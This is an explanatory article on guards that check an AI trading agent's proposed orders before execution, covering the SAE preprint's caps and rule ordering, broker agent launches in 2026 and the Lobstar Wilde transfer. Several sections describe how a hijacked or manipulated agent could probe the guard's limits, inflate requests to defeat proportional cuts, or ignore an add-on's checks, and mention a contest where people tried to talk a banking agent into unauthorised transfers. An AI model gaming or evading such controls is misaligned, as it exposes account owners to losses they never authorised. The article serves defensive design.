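# Checking an AI agent's trades before they are placed: allow, deny or downsize

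## What is checked when an AI agent proposes a trade?

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to decide what to buy and sell in a financial account, and that can place the orders itself. Older automated trading systems mostly turned numbers into forecasts of prices or returns. An LLM agent works in a loop. It takes in news, prices and the state of the account, draws on a stored record of earlier decisions, reasons in text about what to do and issues an order. The result of the order feeds into the next round. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in roughly these terms. It surveys 185 studies, 80 of which put the system's orders or allocations through a backtest (a replay of past prices), a benchmark, a simulation or live trading.

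An AI agent's wrong order moves money, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. The agent may misread an instruction, and text it picks up from the web may steer it. One precaution is to stop the agent from placing orders directly. Instead, it submits a structured order, called a *proposal*, and a separate component, the *guard*, checks the proposal before anything can execute it. The guard can *allow* the order (pass it unchanged), *deny* it (refuse it) or *downsize* it (pass a smaller or less risky version). *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a preprint that tests compliance controls in simulated markets, calls a check made before an order reaches the market a gate. It contrasts this with a detector, which inspects the stream of orders afterwards and raises an alert only once the order has reached the market.

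### The path of one order

An example account holds $100,000. Its owner has recorded limits and goals for it, called the *mandate*. The account may have at most $20,000 in any one stock, may trade only listed stocks (those that trade on an exchange), and may not open or enlarge positions for the rest of any day in which it has lost $3,000. It already holds $12,000 of stock A.

The agent reads that company A's profits beat the forecasts and decides to buy more shares. Its proposal gives the instrument (stock A), the side (buy), the size (100 shares, or $5,000), the price terms (pay no more than $50 a share, a limit order) and a reason. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose test is a replay of past prices, specifies a similar proposal for cryptocurrency trading. That proposal also includes the trading venue and the largest tolerable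 *slippage*, the gap between the price the agent expected and the price the order gets.

The guard compares the proposal with the mandate and the account's records. The purchase would bring the holding of A to $17,000, which is under the limit, the stock is listed, and the account has not lost $3,000 today. The guard therefore allows the order and sends it to the *executor*, the component that holds the account credentials and sends orders to the broker or exchange. The agent has no credentials of its own because it could use them to bypass the guard.

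The broker then runs its own checks, such as whether the account has enough cash, and routes the order to an exchange or to a trading firm that handles retail orders. The guard has already approved the order by then, before anyone could know how many shares the account would get or at what price. Suppose holders of A offer only 60 shares at $50. The account gets a *fill*, a completed purchase, of 60 shares, and the other 40 wait or lapse, so the account buys $3,000 of stock on an order approved for $5,000. If the agent had proposed a market order, which accepts whatever price is on offer, all 100 shares might have filled at an average of $50.40, for $5,040.

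Other proposals to the same account, each starting from the $12,000 holding, end differently:

| Proposal | Holding of A if it fills in full | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $5,000 of A | $17,000 | Allow |
| Buy $15,000 of A | $27,000 | Downsize to $8,000, which brings the holding to $20,000 |
| Buy an unlisted stock | $12,000, unchanged | Deny, since no smaller size would satisfy the mandate |

The guard's decision can also change during the day. If the account has lost $3,000 by noon, then in the afternoon the guard denies the same $5,000 purchase it would have allowed in the morning. Denying that purchase on an ordinary morning, when it breaks no limits, would be a *false block*, the refusal of a legitimate proposal.

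The amounts so far are for stock bought with the account's own cash. Borrowing and contracts such as futures (agreements to buy or sell later at a price fixed now) require a few more measures. *Notional* is the market value that an order or position controls, regardless of how much cash the trader put up. *Leverage* is notional divided by the account's own capital. A trader with $10,000 of capital who controls $50,000 of futures has a leverage of 5, so a 10% fall in price takes half the capital. *Exposure* is how much the account gains or loses when prices move, after offsetting positions. An account that owns $12,000 of A and has sold $5,000 of futures on A moves roughly as $7,000 of the stock would, though the notional of its two positions adds up to $17,000. *Drawdown* is the fall from the account's highest value so far. If the example account rises to $110,000 and then falls to $99,000,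 its drawdown is 10%, even though it is only $1,000 below the starting sum.

### Three things called intent

Writers on trading agents use the word "intent" loosely. In their preprint, for example, Borjigin and colleagues have a field named "intent" in their proposal format, call whatever the agent sends "untrusted intent", and record what the operator means to authorise in an "Intended Policy Spec". These are at least three different things, and a guard can check some of them much more fully than others.

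The fields of the order are the easy part to check. An order such as "Buy 100 shares of A at no more than $50" consists of names and numbers, which a short program can compare with a list of permitted stocks and a cap.

The proposal also includes the agent's reason for the trade, here that A's profits beat the forecasts. An LLM can explain an order fluently, but the explanation may be false or may have had little to do with how the model arrived at the order. Xia and colleagues note that explanations reflect execution faithfully only if the designer ties them to the data the agent observed and keeps structured logs of its decisions. A guard could look up the company's results, but that is a different kind of check from adding $5,000 to $12,000. The order buys the same shares whether the reason is true or invented. Together, the fields and the reason make up the *stated intent*, the agent's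 account of what will be done and why.

What the user wanted is the hardest thing to check. Suppose the owner of the example account is saving for a house and will need most of the money in spring, but never wrote that down. Buying $5,000 of A would respect every recorded limit, but the owner might still have refused it. Borjigin and colleagues judge intent against a four-part record instead of the user's ordinary language: the permitted actions and tools, caps on risk, tighter rules for turbulent markets, and constraints that depend on the state of the account. Anyone with the logs can then use a fixed rule to determine whether an action was out of bounds, and get the same answer each time. However, the record contains only what somebody thought to include, so the spring deadline would be missing.

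All three differ from the order's *effect*, which is the change it makes, once executed, to the account's holdings and risks and to the market. If the $5,000 order fills in full, stock A goes from 12% of the account to 17%. A 20% fall in A would then cost $3,400 instead of $2,400, enough by itself to exceed the $3,000 daily limit. The order's fields don't show this effect because it also depends on the rest of the account and, for a larger order, on how the market responds. An order can therefore match its description and still do harm.

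For the example account, the guard checks the fields of the order against the mandate, taking the $12,000 from the account's records. It does not check the reason for the trade. It protects the user's wishes only as far as the mandate records them, and it calculates only one effect of the trade, the size of the holding after the purchase.

### Brokers open accounts to agents

These distinctions mattered little while people ran such agents mainly in research and as hobby projects. In 2026 retail brokers began to connect agents to live accounts. TradeStation's *MCP Brings AI to Brokerage Accounts* (2026), posted on 17 February, announced that customers could link their accounts to Anthropic's model Claude and place trades through it. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools and data. Most of the later connections also use it.

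On 31 March, Public (2026) began rolling out agents inside its own platform, to selected members first. The investor describes a strategy in plain language, answers the software's follow-up questions, and turns on the finished workflow. Robinhood (2026) opened to outside agents on 27 May. Its customers connect an agent of their choice to a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in that account. The agent can place orders without the customer's input on each one, and the first version covered only stocks. Other platforms have similar designs, and Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* groups Webull and moomoo with Robinhood, and SoFi with Public.

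Interactive Brokers at first required clients to approve every order Claude drafted, as Chmiel (2026) reported on 1 June in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. Clients can now let an AI platform trade in a separately funded "AI Partition" without approving each order, according to the broker's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. They need an individual account without borrowing, and they must first either pass a 12-question test or make at least ten trades over two weeks in the mode that requires approval.

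The German bank Scalable Capital began letting customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok on 25 August, according to the bank's announcement, reported in PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a Charles Schwab pilot, outlined on 15 October, in which traders connect a single model that cannot move client funds.

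Robinhood then built agents into its own app at the end of September, for all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that users can cap how much the agent trades at a time and can require it to ask before each transaction. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase promised rules on maximum trade size "soon" when it announced isolated agent accounts, in a statement quoted in The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots*. A cap on trade size is a guard with one rule. A separate account limits the total an agent can lose, at least where the agent cannot borrow or take on open-ended obligations, but it does not check individual orders.

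Few brokerage customers use agents so far, but the number is growing. The Information reported that Robinhood had more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, among 27.7 million customers, and that most agent users were experimenting rather than handing over their main portfolio. Roberts reports that the company's own figure was over 150,000 by late September, and that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions per account a day, so the count probably includes requests for data as well as orders.

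It is less clear how many trading agents have a guard. The best count so far covers systems that trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) scored 26 systems, of which eight were broker interfaces and most of the rest were open-source projects. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced a limit outside the model before the trade, and 17 of the 26 could execute trades with no required human step. The paper is a preprint based on public code and documentation, so it would miss any safeguard that a broker has not disclosed. In its 2026 report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, warns that agents may act without approval or go beyond what the user intended, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit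 card purchases*. On the platforms whose terms Finder compared, the customer bears the loss.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The best-known mishap of the year involved a bot trading cryptocurrency without a broker. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn that into $1 million, according to ForkLog. Strangers created a token named after the bot, and the bot came to hold about 5% of the supply. On 22 February a user of X asked it for money for an uncle's medical treatment. The bot had made small gifts before, and SolanaFloor puts the intended gift at $300 to $320. Instead, the bot sent its entire holding of the token, about 53 million units, worth some $441,000 at the market price. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, probably because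 there were too few buyers for so large a sale.

Reports disagree about the cause, and none is strong evidence. HODL FM repeats an X user's theory that the bot was supposed to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crashed session that erased the bot's record of what it already owned. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident-database entry with AI-generated text, attributes it to a misread request.

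The bot made a transfer, not a trade. No exchange matched the order with another, and nobody could reverse it. It belongs here because an AI system set an amount and the money left without an effective check on that amount. A limit of, say, $1,000 on any single transfer would have allowed a $300 gift and blocked the one that went out, whether it is valued at $441,000 or at the $40,000 it fetched. The limit would have worked under any of the three explanations, since it does not depend on why the amount is wrong. Finder points out that the brokers' safeguards would not have helped, because the bot was not their customer and the mistake took seconds. That is a fair point about those platforms and about a person watching a feed, but an automatic limit does not need anyone to react. The guard would need to calculate the transfer's value itself, from the number of tokens actually leaving the wallet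 and an independent price. If it relied on the bot's figure, it could have repeated a decimal error and let the whole sum go.

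## How does a guard reach its decision?

The guard for the $100,000 account has three rules, and each can be checked with only a fact or two about the order and the account. An account that trades with borrowed money is harder to protect, because an order that is tolerable in a quiet market can be ruinous in a turbulent one. Borjigin and colleagues specify a guard for such accounts, called Survivability-Aware Execution (SAE), in a March 2026 preprint. Three of the five authors work for True Trading, a trading company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. SAE is designed for agents that trade perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date on the price of a cryptocurrency. The trader puts up collateral, called *margin*, and the exchange closes the position by force if losses use up too much of it.

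### Three records

SAE sits between the agent and the executor. Its first record, the *request*, is the agent's proposal. Besides the fields already described, it includes the proposed leverage and the strategy that produced the order.

The *context* is the information the guard needs beyond the order. One part describes the account: its value, drawdown, open positions, recent trades and margin. Another describes the market: how much prices have been moving, how easy it is to trade, and the funding rate, a regular payment between the buyers and sellers of perpetual futures. The last part, which is less usual, rates how trustworthy the source of the order is. It includes scores for the origin of the agent's add-on software and for how much harm that software could do, and a flag that is set when a monitor detects possible prompt injection (text planted to steer the model).

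The *decision* is to allow, downsize or deny the order, which the paper calls ALLOW, LIMIT and BLOCK. The decision also includes the caps on the order, any waiting period before the next one, any plan for splitting the order into smaller pieces, and the log entries.

The context protects the account only if the agent cannot write it. An agent that supplied its own account balance could get past any cap by giving a false figure. The paper's reference implementation is weak here because the information about where the agent's tools came from is in a field of the agent's own message. Unless other software fills in or signs that field, a compromised agent could leave out the warning.

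### What the specification permits

The guard checks the request and context against SAE's mandate, the four-part record. The first part lists the permitted actions (open, close, modify, cancel) and the permitted tools, venues, contracts and accounts. The second sets the maximum leverage, notional, order rate, slippage, holding time and number of open positions. The third tightens those limits when the market is volatile or hard to trade in, or when funding rates are extreme. The fourth tightens them when the account is in trouble, for instance when its margin is thin, its drawdown is large or it is too concentrated in one contract. An order is within the mandate only if it satisfies all four parts.

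The market and account parts can also change which kinds of order are allowed. In an extreme market, or when margin runs low, the specification may permit only *reduce-only* orders, which can shrink a position but not open or enlarge one.

### From default caps to current caps

SAE calculates the current limits with one formula:

B = B₀ · g(market) · h(account) · q(trust)

B is a set of caps, including caps on leverage, notional and slippage. B₀ holds their default values. The other three factors are numbers that reduce these defaults when something is wrong, and they can differ from cap to cap.

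The market factor, g, depends on volatility, ease of trading and the funding rate. To measure volatility, the guard squares the change in the logarithm of the price over each of the last 60 intervals, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The test used 15-minute intervals, so the measure covered 15 hours. Ease of trading is average trading volume divided by volatility. The guard then labels the market calm, volatile or extreme. The default leverage caps for these labels are 3x, 2x and 1x, which correspond to g values of 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

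The account factor, h, falls as margin shrinks and drawdown grows. The trust factor, q, falls when the agent's software has a doubtful origin or could do a lot of harm, or when the injection flag is set. The operator has to choose how steeply each factor falls.

Because the formula multiplies the factors, several moderate warnings together reduce the cap sharply. Three factors of 0.5 leave an eighth of the default cap, whereas a guard that used only the smallest factor would leave half. Multiplication can also count one problem twice, since a volatile market lowers g directly and also lowers h if it has already caused losses in the account.

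The paper works through an example. An agent asks for 5x leverage, half of the notional allowance and up to 0.8% slippage. The market is extreme, the agent's software scores only 0.3 out of 1 for its origin, and the injection flag is up. The default leverage cap is 3x, the market factor is 1/3 and the trust factor is 0.5. The example leaves out the account factor, which has the same effect as setting it to 1:

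3 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

The formula therefore caps leverage at 0.5x, but the guard allows 1x because the cap is, in the paper's words, "clamped to 1× in practice". The notional limit is 20% of the default, the product of a market factor of 0.5 and a trust factor of 0.4. The guard downsizes the order to these limits, cuts the permitted slippage to 0.3%, and imposes a two-minute wait.

The leverage cap cannot fall below 1x, so once it reaches that floor, further warnings have no effect on leverage. With the paper's numbers, an extreme market lowers the cap from 3x to 1x before trust enters the calculation. The trust and account factors therefore have no effect on the cap in extreme markets, where a mistake costs most. The cap is 1x whether the agent's software is spotless or a monitor has just flagged a planted instruction. On a calm day, the trust factor for that flagged instruction would halve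 the cap from 3x to 1.5x.

For an account with $10,000 of capital, a leverage cap of 1x permits a $10,000 position and a cap of 0.5x permits $5,000. A 20% fall would cost $2,000 at 1x and $1,000 at 0.5x. The notional cap, which has no floor in the example, determines whether this order could get that large. If the default notional allowance equals the account's capital, 20% of it is $2,000 and the looser leverage cap makes no difference. If the allowance is three times the capital, 20% of it is $6,000, and the position can be $1,000 larger than a 0.5x cap would permit.

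The floor may exist because exchanges generally offer no leverage setting below 1x. But an account can reach 0.5x by ordering half as much. A designer who still wants a floor could have the guard deny any order for which the formula gives a lower value.

### The first matching rule decides

The caps set the maximum order size. To choose between allowing, downsizing and denying an order, SAE goes through an ordered list of rules based on the state of the market, the trust ratings and a risk score. The score is the probability that the trader is taking on more and more risk, which a statistical model calculates from the last 200 trades. The default thresholds are 0.50 for downsizing and 0.70 for denying.

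The guard stops at the first rule whose condition holds. That rule sets the outcome and may change the caps again. Suppose the list contains these two rules:

1. If the market is extreme, downsize.
2. If the injection flag is up, deny.

Both conditions hold in the paper's worked example, so the decision depends on which rule the guard checks first. With the rules in this sequence, the guard downsizes the trade with the flag up. It would deny the trade if the sequence were reversed. Adding a broad rule near the top of such a list can therefore disable a stricter one further down, even if the stricter rule is unchanged.

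An order may also match none of the rules, in which case the paper's pseudo-code assigns it no outcome. The next step stops only orders marked for denial, so an unmatched order would continue, reduced to fit the caps. A final catch-all rule that denies any order that reaches it would prevent this.

After checking the rules, the guard replaces the request with the nearest order that fits the caps. It drops the order if a waiting period is running or the account has sent too many orders. Otherwise, it splits the order into pieces if the plan requires that. Finally, it applies the slippage limit and the list of permitted venues and tools, so it can still block an order that passed every rule.

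Other designs avoid the problem of rule order. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a guard for AI agents in general, which the author's company develops. Each of its rules is a ground for refusal, and the guard allows an action only if none applies. Reordering the rules can change the reason it reports but not the outcome. However, this guard cannot downsize a trade.

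A guard can also look up its decision in a table with one cell for every combination of inputs. Borjigin and colleagues packaged SAE as an add-on that users can install in their agents. The publisher's listing, True AI Labs' *SAE Policy Guard* (2026), shows ten installs. A copy on another registry, SatoshiRenZ's *SAE Policy Guard*, includes such a table in its instructions. The table combines a score for the trader's recent behaviour with a score for the market, both from 0 to 1. Its percentages are shares of the normal caps on position size and leverage.

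| Trader's risk score | Market risk below 0.3 | Market risk 0.3 to 0.6 | Market risk above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Allow | Downsize to 75% | Downsize to 50%, in two parts |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Downsize to 75% | Downsize to 50%, in two parts, with a 15-minute wait | Wait 30 minutes, then 25% in three parts |
| Above 0.6 | Downsize to 50%, in two parts, with a 15-minute wait | Wait 30 minutes, then 25% in three parts | Deny for 60 minutes |

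Every pair of scores leads to exactly one cell, so no rule can block another and every case is covered. But a table becomes unwieldy with more inputs. Five scores with three bands each would need 243 cells. The trader's score also suits people better than agents. It rises with "revenge" trades after a loss and with trading outside normal hours, but trading hours mean little for software that trades around the clock. An agent can also escape the check by ignoring the add-on's instructions.

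### Fixed limits and moving ones

Limits on orders are much older than AI agents. Brokers and funds run order-management software with fixed caps on leverage, position size and order rate. In the US, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to make such checks. According to *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a preprint on agents in finance, brokers that provide market access must block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds and reject likely errors by checking price and size.

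Some agents have similar limits built in. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes such an agent for prediction markets, where contracts pay out if a stated event happens. The agent has separate caps for a single order, for all open positions together and for contracts that depend on the same event. It closes a position when the loss exceeds a set share of what the position cost, and opens no new positions once drawdown passes a threshold.

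SAE includes fixed limits as its lowest layer and adds caps that move. A fixed 3x cap cuts a 5x order to 3x whether a careful trader or a hijacked agent sent it. Borjigin and colleagues are therefore only partly right to justify the moving caps by arguing that ordinary software treats the source of its orders as trusted, which is unsafe when the source is an agent with third-party add-ons. The weakness of a fixed cap is that it must leave room for trading on ordinary days, so it is too loose on bad ones. In the worked example, a fixed cap would have allowed 3x leverage in an extreme market, where SAE allowed 1x.

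Limits that respond to the state of the account are not new. *Beyond Forecasting*, for example, has a drawdown rule. The trust ratings are more distinctive, but they are also the hardest part to get right. According to the paper that adds them, origin scores and injection alerts will probably be noisy and drift over time, which would lead to false blocks or missed attacks.

In the SAE paper's own replay of past prices, moving caps kept losses smaller than fixed caps did, but an owner can more easily predict what fixed caps will do. To predict SAE's response to an order, the owner would need the current volatility, trading volume, funding rate, margin and drawdown, along with the risk score and three trust ratings. Any of these inputs can also fail.

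### Missing data and default refusal

Bad market data can mislead any guard that uses prices, and few systems check for it. None of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena scored compares its market data with a second source. Old data is the easiest fault to catch, because the guard can compare a quote's timestamp with the current time. The prediction-market agent's checks reject orders based on outdated data.

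An invalid number is more dangerous because it can stop a rule from applying without a visible error. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on real prices with pretend money. Its data feed once returned an unusable value for the previous closing price. In most programming languages, checking whether an invalid number is larger or smaller than another returns "false", so a rule such as "deny if the price has moved more than 10% since yesterday" would never apply. A check in AllPath's code caught the value. Zhang advises validating data strictly on arrival and making failures conspicuous.

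The account's own records can be wrong too. A broker's response to AllPath once arrived without an order number, and the system recorded it as a submitted order. Five rules that were meant to fire only once were used up on trades that never existed. No automatic check detected the mistake, and the operator found it by reading the journal.

Even correct data goes out of date while an approved order waits. Suppose the guard approves the $5,000 purchase of stock A at 11:55, and at noon the account's loss for the day reaches $3,000. If the executor sends the order at 12:05, it adds to a position that the mandate no longer allows the account to enlarge. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a company's paper about its own general-purpose guard, proposes giving each approval an expiry time, after which the executor must not act until the guard has checked the order again.

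If a value is missing, the guard can either refuse the order or use a cautious estimate, as SAE's add-on does. Without a trading history, the add-on asks the user about recent trades and assumes a risk score of at least 0.5 when in doubt. If market data is missing, it can fall back on a market score of 0.5. Two scores of 0.5 lead to the middle cell of the table, so an order can go through at half size, in two parts, with a 15-minute wait, even when the guard has almost no information about it.

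A guard *fails closed* when it refuses in such cases. Uchibeke's guard fails closed if it cannot reach the service that makes decisions, no policy covers the action, the agent's credentials have expired or the request is incomplete. An operator can reverse this default during development, and the log then records the change. In a public contest, people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, and the guard refused 173 malformed requests among 4,437 decisions. Uchibeke suspects that attackers sent them on purpose. But 150 of them came at the hardest level, where the policy permitted no transfers, so the default made little difference there. Fatmi tested timeouts and emergency stops 200 times on a single computer, and every case ended in a refusal or a deferred decision.

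The agent's own output can also be unreadable. When AllPath cannot parse an analysis, it sends it to a person. *TradeGauntlet*, the simulated market for testing controls, treated an unreadable reply as an instruction to do nothing.

### Orders that need a way through

Refusing an order is the cautious default only when the order would add risk. If the price feed fails while an account holds a leveraged position, a guard that denies every order also blocks the sale that would close it. Zhang exempts the closing of option positions from AllPath's caps on order value because "a gate that can trap the operator in a position is itself a hazard", but AllPath's daily trade limit still applies to closing orders.

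A blocked exit can leave an account holding only half of a trade. In one of AllPath's failures, which the guard did not cause, a program the system relied on disappeared. AllPath had already sold the stock in the trade but could not close the option position for two and a half hours.

*TradeGauntlet* exempts cancellations. Its optional throttle blocks all new orders from an account that has placed at least 20 orders in the past half hour and made more than 90% as many cancellations. Without the exemption, a blocked account couldn't cancel orders the agent no longer wanted, and those orders could still fill.

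SAE's pseudo-code lets the guard answer a denied request with a reduce-only action, but it drops any order that arrives during a waiting period, including sales and cancellations. If implemented as written, the two-minute wait in the worked example would hold the account in its new position for two minutes of an extreme market. An implementation could avoid this by applying the wait only to orders that add risk.

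The guard then has to work out for itself which orders reduce risk, because an order's label is not enough to tell. In an account that holds $12,000 of stock A, selling $12,000 closes the position. Selling $30,000 leaves the account owing $18,000 of borrowed shares, with no limit on its possible loss because the price can keep rising. Options are harder to judge because traders often buy one option to limit the loss on another they have sold. Wang and Saxena point out that the risk can grow many times over if the protective option is missing. AllPath only buys options, which makes its blanket exemption safer than it would be elsewhere. In general, the guard should compare the whole position before and after the order.

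### Reasons for the agent

If the guard denies an order without explanation, the agent has to guess what was wrong. It may send the same order again, switch to another stock or give up, even if a smaller order would have been allowed. Uchibeke's guard returns each refusal with a short code for the reason, such as an exceeded limit or a forbidden recipient, and a sentence that the agent's software can pass on to the user. The models in *TradeGauntlet* received the reasons for any rejected orders once per simulated minute. The study did not compare sessions with and without these reasons, so it cannot show how much they helped.

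Giving reasons also helps a manipulated agent. If the guard replies that the limit is $20,000 and the holding is $12,000, the agent can calculate that an $8,000 order will pass. Keeping the figures secret gives little protection, because a few trial orders of different sizes would reveal them. Disclosing a simple cap does little harm, since the owner has accepted even the largest order that passes.

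Rules about trust and market conditions are more sensitive, because a manipulated agent could learn to wait for a calm spell or to send its orders through software with a better score. Borjigin and colleagues do not study attackers who probe the guard and adapt to it, which they leave for future work. The participants in Uchibeke's contest did not have the policy, so their failure is weak evidence of how an attacker who knows the rules would do. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent which cap it exceeded and record the trust ratings only in the owner's log.

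### Replaying a decision from the log

An owner may want to know months later why the guard let an order through. SAE's log records the rule that matched, the caps in force, the state of the account, the market and the trust ratings, and the timing. In the paper's simulator, the log also includes the order the agent requested and the order after reduction. Given the same data and settings, the guard should reach the same decision.

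Fatmi defines such a record more formally. It contains a sequence number, a hash of the proposed action, the version of the rules, a hash of the system's state, the outcome, the time, and a hash of the previous record. A *hash* is a short string computed from data so that almost any change to the data produces a different string. Because each record includes the hash of the one before it, anyone who recomputes the hashes can detect a later alteration. This does not stop a faulty or dishonest logging program from writing a false record.

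A hash cannot be turned back into the data, so the operator must also keep the original orders, rules and account states. The operator can then rerun the decision step without calling the language model or sending an order. For SAE, the log must also include the risk score itself or the exact version of the model that produced it, because a retrained model may score the same trades differently.

Replay is useful for testing new rules on old orders. If the owner of the example account were considering lowering the limit per stock from $20,000 to $15,000, replay would show that the guard would have cut the $5,000 purchase of A to $3,000. It would not show what the agent would have done next. The smaller purchase would have changed the account and the information the agent saw, so the agent might have proposed different trades. *TradeGauntlet* avoids this problem by having the models make new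 decisions under each set of controls, which is possible only because its market is simulated.

A guard needs a record of fills as well as decisions. AllPath once showed an order's submission time, 16:27 on a Monday, as its fill time. The order filled at 09:34 the next morning, so the operator was misinformed for 17 hours. A guard that made the same mistake would base its next calculation on shares the account did not yet own.

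## When should a guard shrink an order instead of refusing it or asking a person?

The simplest way to downsize an order is to take the smaller of two numbers, the size the agent requested and the largest size the guard can permit:

permitted size = min(request, cap)

This is how the example account's $15,000 purchase of stock A became an $8,000 one, while the $5,000 purchase went through unchanged.

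An order often has several numbers that can break a limit. Borjigin and colleagues therefore define downsizing in SAE as a *projection*. Of all the orders that fit the caps, the guard picks the one closest to the request:

a\* = arg min D(a, a_req), over all orders a in F(B)

Here a_req is the requested order, F(B) is the set of orders that fit the caps B, and D measures how far apart two orders are. "Arg min" means the order with the smallest distance. For D, the paper suggests a weighted sum of the squared differences in leverage, notional and order rate.

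If every field has its own cap, the projection takes the smaller of the proposed value and the cap in each field, and the weights make no difference. The weights matter when one cap covers several numbers, because they determine how much the guard cuts from each. Suppose a mandate allows $20,000 across stocks B and C together, and the agent proposes $15,000 of B and $10,000 of C. With equal weights, the closest permitted pair is $12,500 of B and $7,500 of C, a cut of $2,500 each. If B has a quarter of C's weight, the guard cuts B by $4,000 and C by $1,000.

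The closest permitted order can be larger than the request. If an exchange accepts no order below $10, the permitted sizes are zero and anything from $10 up to the cap, so the closest to a $7 request is $10. A guard therefore needs a separate rule that it never increases an order.

### Inflated requests

Some guards might cut a request by a percentage instead of reducing it to a fixed amount. Suppose one guard has a fixed cap of $8,000 and another halves every order in a volatile market. An agent wants to buy $10,000 of stock:

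| Agent's request | Passed under a fixed $8,000 cap | Passed if the guard halves it |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |

The agent gains nothing by asking for more than a fixed cap, but it can defeat the proportional cut by asking for twice what it wants. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked could start doing this if it sees its fills, as the models in *TradeGauntlet* do, and notices that its orders come back at half size. A proportional cut also penalises an agent that asks for exactly what it wants.

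SAE avoids the problem by applying its percentages to the cap. In a bad market the cap might fall to half its normal value, but an order below the reduced cap is still allowed in full.

A fixed cap limits inflated requests but doesn't penalize them, so an agent that always asks for far too much will trade at the cap every time. The guard then in effect chooses the size of every trade, although its cap was meant only as an upper limit.

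### What the loss bound covers

Borjigin and colleagues derive a limit on how much a capped order can lose. They assume that loss changes at most in proportion to exposure:

|ℓ(e) − ℓ(e′)| ≤ L · ‖e − e′‖

In this formula, e and e′ are the exposures that two possible orders create, and ℓ is the loss over one time step. L is the most that the loss can change for each extra dollar of exposure. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If the guard keeps exposure at or below a budget B, then

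ℓ(e) − ℓ(0) ≤ L · ‖e‖ ≤ L · B

The left-hand side is how much more the account loses with the order than without it. If a stock can fall by at most 10% in one step, L is 0.1, and an order capped at $20,000 can add at most $2,000 to the loss. The derivation takes L as given, so the accuracy of the dollar figure depends on how accurately L estimates the largest possible price move. If the stock drops 30% on bad news, a $20,000 order loses $6,000.

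The same paper also bounds the reduced order's loss, which can exceed the original's by at most L times the distance between the two orders. This bound still allows the smaller order to do worse, which can happen with hedges.

Forced liquidation breaks the assumption behind both bounds. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000 of margin, and the exchange closes the position once losses reach that amount (real exchanges act sooner). The price falls 20% and recovers fully before the step ends. A $49,000 position is down $9,800 at the lowest price, stays open, and ends the step with no loss. A $51,000 position would be down $10,200, so the exchange closes it during the fall and the extra $2,000 of exposure costs the trader $10,000. The jump in loss is just as large between positions a dollar below and a dollar above $50,000, so no fixed value of L can bound it. Borjigin and colleagues acknowledge this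 gap, leave liquidation out of the bound, and rely on their replay of past prices to examine it.

The bound also covers only one step. In the paper's replay a step lasts 15 minutes, and cryptocurrency trades around the clock, so a day has 96 steps. If the price can fall at most 1% in each step, a $20,000 cap limits the loss per step to $200. But an agent that restores its position to $20,000 after every fall could lose 96 times that, or $19,200, in a day without breaking the cap. To prevent this, the guard needs a separate limit on the day's losses, like the example account's $3,000 rule.

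### Orders that are safer whole

Suppose an account holds $80,000 of shares and the agent wants to protect it against a fall. It proposes a $60,000 *short*, a position that gains when the price drops, on the same shares. The guard has a $20,000 cap on order size. If the short offsets the shares dollar for dollar, the three outcomes are:

| Decision | Size of the short | Exposure left | Loss if the shares fall 10% |
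|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $60,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Downsize | $20,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Deny | None | $80,000 | $8,000 |

The smaller order leaves the account with three times the exposure the agent planned. The account loses $4,000 more than it would with the full hedge, which equals the limit set by SAE's second bound (0.1 times the $40,000 cut).

Refusing the hedge would be worse still, because the account already holds the shares. Refusal is better if the account starts in cash and the agent proposes to buy the $80,000 of shares and open the $60,000 short together. Allowing the purchase and cutting the short to $20,000 would create $60,000 of exposure, while denying both orders would leave nothing at risk. The guard could also cut both orders to a third of their size, which would leave about $6,700 of exposure and keep the proportions of the agent's plan.

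The cap caused trouble here because it limited the size of the order instead of the account's exposure after the trade. With a $20,000 limit on net exposure, the guard would have allowed the full hedge. It could also have reduced an excessive hedge. For example, a $200,000 short would leave the account with $120,000 of exposure to a *rise* in the price, and the guard could cut the short to $100,000 to bring that exposure down to $20,000. In practice, a short on a similar share or an index offsets the holding only partly and requires margin, so the guard may still need an outer limit on notional value.

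The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes a pair of orders at Citigroup's London broker in May 2018. A client was moving its holdings to Citigroup from another bank, and the broker had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares of one company at the day's closing price. Together the two orders would have left the broker with no exposure. The exchange rejected both because each was above its €20 million limit for a single order.

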